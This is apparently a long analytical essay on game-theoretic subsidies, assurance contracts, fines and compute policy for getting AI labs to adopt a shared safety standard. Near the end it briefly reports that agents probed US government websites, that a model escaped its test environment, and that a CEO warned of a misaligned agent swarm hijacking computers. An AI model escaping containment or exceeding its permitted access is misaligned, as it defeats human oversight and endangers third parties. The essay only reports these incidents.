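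Bilò and colleagues dispute this result. They note that, if it were right, their subsidised equilibria and k-implementable outcomes would coincide for the same amount of money. They state that the characterisation in the 2004 paper's Theorem 1, which contains the formula, "is not correct", but they leave the details to an extended version and do not say which step fails. Their summary of k-implementation has the payer committing to payments when a target outcome occurs, whereas the 2004 definition allows payments in any outcome. If the payer could pay only at the target, the formula would fail, since paying D 6 when all four labs adopt would not move the labs away from an outcome where none do. Under the original definition, the proof seems sound for any finite game with at least two players. (With one player, there is no other case in which to put the bonus.) Simple arithmetic confirms the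 four-lab result without the theorem.

### The guarantee for four labs

The payer guarantees each adopter the difference between its adoption cost and its gains from fellow adopters, whenever that difference is positive.

| Payment to | No other adopters | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 24 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 36 | 26 | 16 | 6 |

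No lab can now lose by adopting. If all four adopt, the payer owes only the 6 for D. Flat payments would cost 96 to achieve the same result, and even the ranked payments of the divide-and-conquer scheme would cost 36.

Even with the guarantee, some labs can do equally well by adopting or defecting. D gets 36 either way, so it needs a token bonus for adopting. Monderer and Tennenholtz would pay the bonus only when some other lab stays out, which keeps the final bill at exactly 6. A careful payer would give every adopter a token bonus in every case. Otherwise A would get 16 by adopting alone, the same as by defecting, and might not adopt.

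The payer must also be able to pay much more than 6. If only C and D adopt, it owes them 14 and 26, or 40 in total, and no other combination costs as much. The payer can reduce this exposure by signing labs up in order. Once A has adopted, the most the payer could owe is 32. This maximum falls to 16 after B adopts and to 6 after C adopts.

The payer could also give up on D and guarantee only A, B and C, which costs 4 in equilibrium and at most 24 in any outcome. Choosing the cheapest promises when several outcomes are acceptable is NP-hard in general. The 2004 paper's proof was wrong, but Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) gave correct proofs in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*. They also found an efficient method for games with strategic complementarity when the aim is to limit the largest payment to any one player.

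Novikov and Tsvetkov proved a closely related theorem in 2000, according to Novikov's 2026 survey. A manager wants each of several agents to take a planned action, and each agent's cost depends on what the others do. The manager promises to reimburse each agent who follows the plan for its actual cost and to add a small bonus. Agents who depart from the plan get nothing. Following the plan is then each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The survey calls this the decomposition of the agents' game, because each agent can decide as if it were alone.

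A lab's cost of following the plan is its adoption cost minus its gains from fellow adopters. Covering that cost whenever it is positive gives the table above. By the theorem, if pay depends only on an agent's own action, the plan is an equilibrium but may not be the only one. A flat payment of 6 to D has this weakness.

### Pledges that bind only if enough labs sign

Much of the exposure arises because a lab may adopt the standard before it knows who else will. An assurance contract removes that risk by binding those who sign only if enough others sign too. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike. If the mayor promises to start work only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody's effort will be wasted. But everyone may still refuse, because anyone who expects someone else to refuse has no reason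 to agree.

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract promises a payment to people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose a town wants to fund a dike. If at least K people accept the contract, each of them pays S and gets the dike. If fewer accept, each of them receives F and pays nothing. When K is the whole town, accepting is each person's best choice, whatever the others do. If everyone else accepts, one more acceptance gets the dike built, and the person pays $80 for something worth $100 (example figures from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, 2017). If anyone else refuses, the person receives F. F can be tiny, and in equilibrium the organiser never pays it.

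A payer could offer the four labs a similar pledge. If all four sign, they must all adopt the standard, and D receives slightly more than 6. If any lab refuses, the labs that signed may keep their own practices and receive a token payment. Signing is then best for every lab, and the payer's exposure falls from 40 to little more than 6. More generally, *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that a designer who can add new choices to a game can deal with both unwanted equilibria and collusion at no cost.

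The drawback is that each lab has a veto. If D's adoption cost turns out to be 37, D refuses and nobody adopts, whereas A, B and C would still adopt under the guarantee. As a compromise, a pledge could bind once three labs have signed, with the payer covering the shortfalls in the table above.

Park suggests also limiting the payer's exposure by dividing a fixed prize among however many players adopt. Suppose the payer offers the four labs a pot of slightly more than 24. A and B would each get at least 22 by adopting, whatever the others did, so both adopt. C can then count on at least 28, and D on slightly more than 36. Full adoption is the only equilibrium, and all four labs have the same terms. Equal flat grants would need to total 64 to achieve the same result.

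| Offer (leaving out tokens) | Cost if all four adopt | Most the payer could owe | Result if D's cost is 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee to each adopter | 6 | 40 | A, B and C adopt, at a cost of 4 |
| Pledge that binds if three sign | 6 | 20 | A, B and C adopt, at a cost of 4 |
| Pledge that binds if all four sign | 6 | 6 | Nobody adopts |
| Pot of 24, shared equally | 24 | 24 | A, B and C adopt, at a cost of 24 |

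All these offers depend on knowing roughly what the labs want. Park notes that a payer who knows only the odds of each player's preferences can't tell how many adopters to expect, so it can't limit its insurance to disappointing turnouts and will sometimes have to pay. In Tabarrok's example, where people's values for a costless public good are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the contract that earns the organiser most fails about half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that such contracts will rarely raise large sums, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

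Experiments are more encouraging. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 test by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods. Tabarrok, who has worked with both researchers since that test, wrote in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that refund bonuses "work" in the laboratory. But laboratory participants have little reason to doubt that the experimenter will pay.

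### Would the labs believe it?

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the payer's only power is its reliability. Suppose the labs think the payer is 80% likely to keep its word. A guarantee of 16 is then worth only 12.8 to A, so A would not adopt alone. To compensate, the payer must divide every figure in the guarantee by 0.8. This raises the cost of full adoption from 6 to 7.5 and the largest possible bill from 40 to 50. The larger possible bill may make the promise harder to believe.

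A public treasury can usually find the money, but a later government may not want to pay, so the guarantee would need to be a legal obligation rather than a policy announcement. A private cloud company could sign an ordinary contract and deposit the 40 with a third party in advance. This would probably be more convincing than a promise alone, though it would tie up nearly seven times what the company expects to spend.

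The payer may also have to compensate several labs at once. A guarantee costs little when the only threat to a standard is each lab's fear that the others won't adopt it, but a lot when the standard is worth less than expected. If each fellow adopter turned out to be worth 5 instead of 10, a payer that had promised to cover actual shortfalls would owe the four labs a total of 36, even with full adoption. If it had promised only the fixed amounts in the table, the labs would start to leave. A treasury could absorb such a loss more easily than a cloud company whose main customers include the same labs. A bad year for the labs could be a bad year for the company too, so the fixed pot would suit it better.

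### Could the labs stage a failure?

An overly generous promise gives players a reason to fail on purpose so they can collect it. Monderer and Tennenholtz's example has this flaw if the players can share money. Two users choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a service halves its value to each user. To get them to choose different services, the payer promises user 1 an extra 10 if both choose the fast service, and user 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. If each user acts alone, user 1 chooses the fast service, user 2 chooses the slow one, and the payer owes nothing. But if they both choose the fast service and split the money, they get 16 between them instead of 10. Promising slightly more than 1 to user 1 and slightly more than 4 to user 2 would separate them without giving them a reason to collude.

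The labs could do the same if the payer promised to refund each adopter's whole cost whenever any lab stayed out. If A stayed out, the payer would owe 80 to the other three. They would gain 44 compared with full adoption, more than enough to compensate A for its loss of 14.

The exact guarantee avoids this problem in the four-lab example. A lab that adopts receives a total equal to its adoption cost or its gains from fellow adopters, whichever is larger, so it never benefits when another lab stays out. Novikov's survey reports a similar result by Goubko for the Novikov-Tsvetkov scheme, in which following the plan is best for every coalition as well as every agent, even if coalition members can pay one another.

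In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that a costless promise can protect an outcome against group deviations, whatever the players outside the group do, only if the outcome is already a strong equilibrium. So if C and D could both gain by writing a laxer standard, as in the earlier variation, the guarantee in the table wouldn't stop them from leaving together.

The labs could also pretend that some of them had not adopted the standard. Suppose A and B follow it but do not declare it, and all four labs still get the full benefits. The payer sees only C and D adopting and owes them 40. The four labs then have 160 in total, compared with 126 if they all declare adoption. To prevent this, the payer must check whether every lab has adopted, including labs it doesn't expect to pay. With a flat payment to D, it would need to check only D.

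A government could require all the labs to open their records to inspectors and could prosecute them for false declarations, but a cloud company can do neither. It can see how its own customers use its machines, but this covers only part of a safety standard and excludes labs that run their models elsewhere. Every lab would have to agree to an independent audit before the company could safely offer the guarantee.

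## Is adopting an AI safety standard a coordination game at all?

The cheap subsidies described so far depend on strategic complementarity, meaning that each lab's incentive to adopt the standard grows as others adopt it. Without complementarity, sustaining full adoption costs many times more, and the payer has to keep paying for as long as the standard lasts. Ranking the labs or promising to insure them against low adoption saves nothing in that case, because no lab was waiting for others to adopt.

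So far in the four-lab example, a lab outside the standard gets the same payoff whatever its rivals do. Suppose instead that an outsider gains e for each lab that adopts. It might win customers who don't want to wait for a slower rival's next model, or researchers who want to work somewhere faster. If all four labs adopt and one then leaves, it gets its own-practice payoff plus 3e. The payer has to cover any excess over 30.

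| Outsider's gain per adopter (e) | A | B | C | D | Cost of holding full adoption | Cost of making it the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 26 | 60 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 96 | 96 |
| 12 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 42 | 120 | 120 |

Each additional adopter is worth 10 to a lab inside the standard and e to a lab outside it, so each one raises the incentive to adopt by 10 − e. At e = 4 the incentive still rises by 6 per adopter, but B and C now need payments as well as D. At e = 10 it doesn't change, and every lab must be paid its full adoption cost whatever the others do. At e = 12 it falls by 2 per adopter, so labs have more reason to leave as more rivals comply, and the total subsidy rises above the 96 that the labs give up by adopting.

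The last two columns also converge. With strong complementarity, a payer can save 30 by finding a cheap way to get the labs to start together, but at e = 10 or more this saves nothing.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

The values of e in the table are illustrative. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead derives firms' incentives from a model of an AI race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). The capability frontier is the level of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g that is less than 1.

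A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk either stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does, and a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly changing, risk.

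| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms that start level at the threshold never pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing is not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer to race, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because only people outside the firms want the safer outcome.

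The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Slowing down doesn't slow the rival, so the firm gives up the full growth in its own profit, (1 − g)α. Between the cutoffs, pacing is better for both firms if they do it together, but racing is better against a rival that races. This is the coordination problem the earlier subsidies were designed to solve. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

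One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit flow, pacing together is worth 0.400 and racing together is worth 0.345. If the leader slows down but its rival does not, the leader has to resume racing once the rival catches up, and it gets 0.340. A failed attempt to slow down costs the leader about 1.5% of its expected profit, while both firms would gain 16% if the slowdown lasted.

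The paper has no outside payer, but these figures suggest where a subsidy would have the most effect. In the middle region, a small payment could cover the loss from going first, and it could stop once both firms were pacing. In the bottom region, payments would have to continue for as long as the payer wanted the pacing to last. If the effective hazard were 0.3, for example, racing would be worth 0.435, so each firm would need payments worth at least 9% of its pacing profits. In the top region, pacing is already an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, so a subsidy would add little.

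Faster progress in safety, a greater risk of disaster, and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth, so a payer could fund safety research instead of paying labs. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

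The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the frontier is already far enough above the threshold, firms following the pacing strategy keep racing, because the danger would continue while they waited for safety to catch up and they would lose too much growth by waiting. If a payer waits until models are well ahead of safety, the cheap equilibrium may no longer be available.

Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a firm's internal capability becomes visible to its rival. A firm can then race in secret and build a lasting lead before the other responds. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.6 units of time. A racing firm could more than triple its profit in that time if its rival stood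 still. Firms can therefore benefit from letting outsiders see their internal models, though checking what they show is a separate problem.

The model assumes that both firms agree on the hazard, but real labs may not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A lab that believes this should want to pace almost regardless of what it gives up, while a lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated will behave as if it were in the bottom region. If the two compete, the sceptical lab will be the one holding out, and evidence about the risk might change its mind more cheaply than a subsidy would.

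### Races in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple AI race. Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever got furthest won a prize, and tied players split it. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

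Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduced the game for language models and set out its payoffs. A player gets the following amounts in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player 1.4 more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. If these were the only payoffs, subsidizing one player to choose Safe would not change the other's incentive, so the subsidy would have to give each player 1.4 in every round. With four players, the gain from choosing Unsafe rises from 1.27 when the other three choose Unsafe to 1.33 when they all choose Safe, so getting some players to choose Safe makes Unsafe slightly more attractive to the rest.

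But the players are also competing for a prize of 100, and a setback wipes out everything the winner has earned, which changes the game. The next table gives the expected payoffs for a whole race, calculated from those rules, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Highest setback risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
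| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, each player does better with Unsafe whether its rival plays Safe or Unsafe, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's bottom region. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, and both prefer matching on Safe, so the race is a coordination game. The same per-round payoffs can therefore produce either kind of game, depending on how dangerous it is to win recklessly.

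Players who can vary their choices can also gain by deviating from Safe. Against a rival that always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe once in a nine-round race breaks the tie and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99, even in the 90% treatment. Mutual caution therefore lasts only if players expect their rivals to respond to an Unsafe choice.

Participants' choices did not closely follow the risk level. They often chose Unsafe in all three treatments, although the most common rate of Unsafe play was lower in the 90% risk treatment. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% treatments, a comparison they had planned in advance. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

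The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This looks like complementarity, although the per-round payoffs contain none. Participants may have understood the whole race, or they may simply have reciprocated.

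The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a lead of one step cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seems to have made them slightly more likely to choose it again.

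Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven language models and two to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs, and relabeling the two choices could change how a model played. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted differently to risk and to their opponents. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. These results are a reason not to use language models to predict how labs would respond to a subsidy.

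### Would a lab stay if its rivals were bound?

An outside payer can't observe a lab's payoffs directly, so it has to infer them from what companies say and do. Much of this evidence is of limited use because it fits both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, as the employees' petition and a lab's refusal to slow down alone both do. The payer needs to know whether the lab would keep to the standard once its rivals were bound by it.

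In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, this is how a player in a coordination game would behave. But Anthropic also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a lab that continued while others paused could inherit the lead. The two statements are compatible if a lab would cheat only when it could do so unseen. That would put the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, with a lag that may be too long.

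Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the offer was a genuine call to slow down. Making a conditional promise carries little risk if the condition is unlikely to be met.

Amodei's September essay is more informative because it separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei left common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A third step would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. This suggests that outside evaluators are a small burden to Anthropic compared with what it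 gains from them, so it needs no subsidy to accept them. The same reasoning doesn't extend to limits on pace, which Anthropic would adopt only with others.

The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down. Their support is consistent with complementarity, though it doesn't commit their companies to anything. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

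A leading lab gains if a slowdown keeps every lab where it is. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival catches up, so whether pacing favours Anthropic depends on what the rules require of the labs behind it.

### A standards body with three founders

The planned standards body is better evidence than speeches, because setting one up takes money and staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing it before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan reported.

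The three labs first wanted the government involved. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

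The founders do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. In September they had not settled the membership rules, and they did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to join the first round of assessments. So the known participants are the three labs that proposed the body. A payer would most like to see it attract a lab that was initially reluctant, and it hasn't yet done so.

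The body's planned work does look like a coordination game. As 李 described, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. A lab gains more from an accredited auditor if its rivals and customers recognise the same accreditation. Outsiders gain little when others adopt such rules, so e is probably small.

The published plans don't mention a limit on how fast members may train new models. Such a limit would have the largest e of any part of a standard, since every lab that obeyed it would give the others time to get ahead. A payer should therefore price the limit separately from the shared tests. If it pays for both as a package, it may spend most of its money on the limit while believing that it is paying for the tests.

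More companies signed a lighter agreement at the White House on 30 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the earlier plan, so their companies' signatures suggest that they objected to its terms or enforcement rather than to any common rules at all. But the companies had little to lose by signing a voluntary plan, so a payer can't infer from their signatures whether they would stay in a demanding one.

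### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The review mentioned earlier, which covered twelve developers' policies, found a similar tendency to measure risk relative to competitors.

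Clauses like this create complementarity, but only in one direction. They describe what a lab may do when a rival is careless, a freedom that a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want. They don't commit the lab to anything when its rivals are careful.

A clause that tightened a lab's rules once its rivals tightened theirs would be more useful to a payer. Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others do is an informal version of such a clause. If several labs put these clauses in contracts, they could create some of the complementarity that a subsidy needs to work. A payer might then spend its money better by helping to draft and audit the clauses than by paying labs to adopt a standard.

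Amodei has also argued that responsible behaviour spreads without any agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. According to Amodei, once a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".

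In the four-lab example, this would make e negative, because a lab outside the standard would lose recruits or customers to each lab inside it. If an outsider lost just 2 for each adopter, D would get 36 − 6 = 30 by leaving. That is no more than it gets by staying, so full adoption would hold without a subsidy. Adoption still wouldn't start by itself, since A would lose 16 by adopting alone.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from a chief executive whose company benefits if people believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but argues that Anthropic's strategy pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Both effects can occur at once. Recruits may reward a lab for good evaluations while customers reward its competitors for faster releases. In that case, e would be negative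 for one part of a standard and large for another.

### Pausing without waiting for anyone

OpenAI has also slowed down without asking its rivals to join it. In September 2026, it stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused some training over the summer, after a model escaped its test environment, and had moved resources to safety.

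These pauses count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab always loses by slowing down alone. They don't show complementarity, though, because OpenAI's decision didn't depend on what other labs did. More likely, its own incentives had changed. After an embarrassing incident, a lab can lose more by continuing to train than by stopping, at least for a few weeks.

Adoption costs can therefore change over time. If an incident cut D's cost from 36 to 28 for a few months, D would stay in the standard without a payment, and a payer could sign a contract with it much more cheaply than in a quiet period. The commitment would have to last, because a lab that signs while it is worried may want to leave once it has repaired its safeguards and its rivals have moved ahead.

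Short pauses by a single lab are also weak evidence about a long slowdown. A lab can make up for two lost weeks, but it could lose its best customers and researchers if it fell a year behind the frontier. Anthropic made a related point in June, saying that one lab can pause immediately but that this mostly changes who is in front.

### The labs furthest from agreement

The founders of the standards body resemble A, B and C more than D. They sell access to models that they run themselves, and they already publish safety policies. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a harder choice. They can test a model before release, but they can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it afterwards. A standard that required either would cost them most of their business. A payer could reduce that cost by offering them separate rules covering only what they can do before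 release.

US labs and policymakers also worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, as its open-weight models are catching up, Axios reported. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. So a standard for US labs would probably have to work without some of their strongest competitors adopting it.

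That is expensive in the four-lab example. If e = 0 and the payer leaves D out, keeping A, B and C in the standard costs 4. If D also takes business worth 5 from each adopter, and a lab can avoid that loss by leaving the standard, the cost rises to 15, because a payer that can't bring D in must compensate the others for the business they lose to it.

Leaving D out is even less attractive when outsiders gain from others' adoption. At e = 4, keeping A, B and C in the standard costs 24 and keeping all four in costs 26, so adding D costs only 2 more, if the payer has some way to reach it. D gets 48 in either case, from its rivals' restraint if it stays outside and partly from the payer if it joins.

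Another way to deal with reluctant labs is to let them join later. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. A standard that binds leaders and followers equally from the first day would therefore restrict followers when, in this equilibrium, they would still be racing. The planned standards body may avoid this problem, because Meta and open-source developers could come under its rules later if their models reach a certain capability.

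The leaders would have to accept this, and they may not want to. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the US lead in AI. If the followers keep racing until they reach the threshold, the leaders will lose some of that advantage and may ask the payer to compensate them.

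## What could a regulator or a compute provider offer?

Lab D would gain 6 by leaving the standard, and a payer can remove that gain either by paying D to stay or by fining it for leaving. D stays if

30 + subsidy ≥ 36 − penalty

so a fine of 6 gives D the same incentive as a payment of 6. The difference is who bears the cost. With the subsidy, the payer spends 6 and D ends up with 36. With the fine, D stays, no money changes hands, and D ends up with 30.

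Fines save even more when no lab has adopted the standard yet. Grants of 16 to each of the four labs would bring them all in at a total cost of 64. A fine of slightly more than 16 on every lab outside the standard would have the same effect and cost the payer nothing once all four had adopted it.

But a fine works only within the reach of the authority behind it. If D could move abroad at a cost of 4, a fine could replace at most 4 of the subsidy D needs, and the payer would have to cover the other 2. Fines also make it easy to impose a bad standard. Suppose each fellow adopter were worth only 2, so that full adoption gave each lab 6. Sustaining the standard with subsidies would cost 72, and most governments would ask whether it was worth having. A fine of 30 on each outsider would also sustain it, but the labs would bear the same 72 as a loss that appeared in no one's budget.

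Han, Pereira and colleagues compared sanctions and rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021). In their race model, a sanction slows down teams that skip precautions and a reward speeds up teams that take them. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only sanctions can lead to over-regulation and too little innovation. Some of the researchers from the 2021 study proposed a compromise in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Teams choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those that break it face a sanction.

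Rewards can also be very expensive when the prize for winning is large. In the low-risk version of the race experiment described earlier, a player who always chose Unsafe had an expected payoff up to 55.8 higher than one who always chose Safe. Rewards large enough to reverse this for both players would cost about 112 per race, more than the prize of 100. A fine of the same size would cost nothing if both players complied.

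### What the payment could consist of

| Form | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The payer | Public budgets are small beside lab revenues |
| Tax relief | Taxpayers | Worth little to a lab without taxable profits |
| Government contracts reserved for adopters | Labs that would rather stay outside | Weak if a lab sells little to the government |
| Lighter supervision or liability protection | People harmed by accidents | Gives labs less reason to be careful |
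| Cheaper or earlier compute | The compute provider | Can speed up the race |
| Penalty for staying outside | Labs that would rather stay outside | Hard to enforce abroad |

Tax relief works best for profitable companies, and frontier labs may not be profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A credit that a lab can use only against future profits is worth less to it today than the same amount in cash.

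Reserving government contracts for labs that adopt the standard can cost the government little extra. Suppose each of the four labs already earns 6 from sales to the government, and the example's payoffs include this income. The government then announces that if any labs adopt the standard, it will divide the whole 24 equally among them and buy nothing from the rest. A gains 18 in sales by adopting alone, which is more than the 16 it gives up. Once A has adopted, B gets 16 if it adopts and 14 if it doesn't. Once both have adopted, C gets 22 if it adopts and 18 if it doesn't. D then gets 30 either way, so a token extra payment is enough to persuade it to adopt. Full adoption becomes the only equilibrium, and that token payment is the government's only added spending.

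This is the shared pot described earlier, funded with money the government was going to spend anyway. As with a fine, D bears the cost. The government would also have to do without D's models if D refuses, and it may not want to if they are the best available.

### Compute is not neutral money

Cash and compute worth the same amount can have different effects on safety, because a lab can use compute to build a more dangerous model. Jensen and colleagues study this in a model where labs compete for a prize and divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. For each lab,

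p = B Xₚ^β

s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ is the compute a lab spends on performance and Xₛ is the compute it spends on safety. Performance, p, determines how likely the lab is to win. Safety, s, is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly more compute improves the results. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

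A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In the basic version, any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every lab suffers a loss.

If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by c > 1, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ > α/β, this factor is below 1, so more compute makes the lab less safe. Jensen and colleagues find that the same cutoff applies in equilibrium when labs are identical. Cheaper compute then lowers safety if θ > α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

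If α and β are both 1/2, the cutoff for θ is 1. If two labs each have a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, the chance that neither does is 81%. If both labs quadruple all their compute, that chance falls to 67% when θ is 2 but rises to 86% when θ is 1/2. A payer that doesn't know θ can't tell whether cheap compute for everyone would help or harm. If θ is above the cutoff, a tax on compute would make the labs safer.

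There is little evidence about θ. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they also cite a 2022 Anthropic study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, which is some evidence for a weaker trade-off.

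### Which lab should get cheap compute?

A modest discount for a single lab reduces safety if θ isn't too low, for much the same reason as when compute gets cheaper for everyone. An enormous discount can increase safety, because the other labs can hardly compete. The favoured lab no longer has to worry about losing, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%.

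This is an argument for creating a near-monopoly, and it depends on the prize having a fixed size. A lab that valued better performance for its own sake might keep racing even without rivals. The argument also doesn't help a payer that wants four labs to share a standard.

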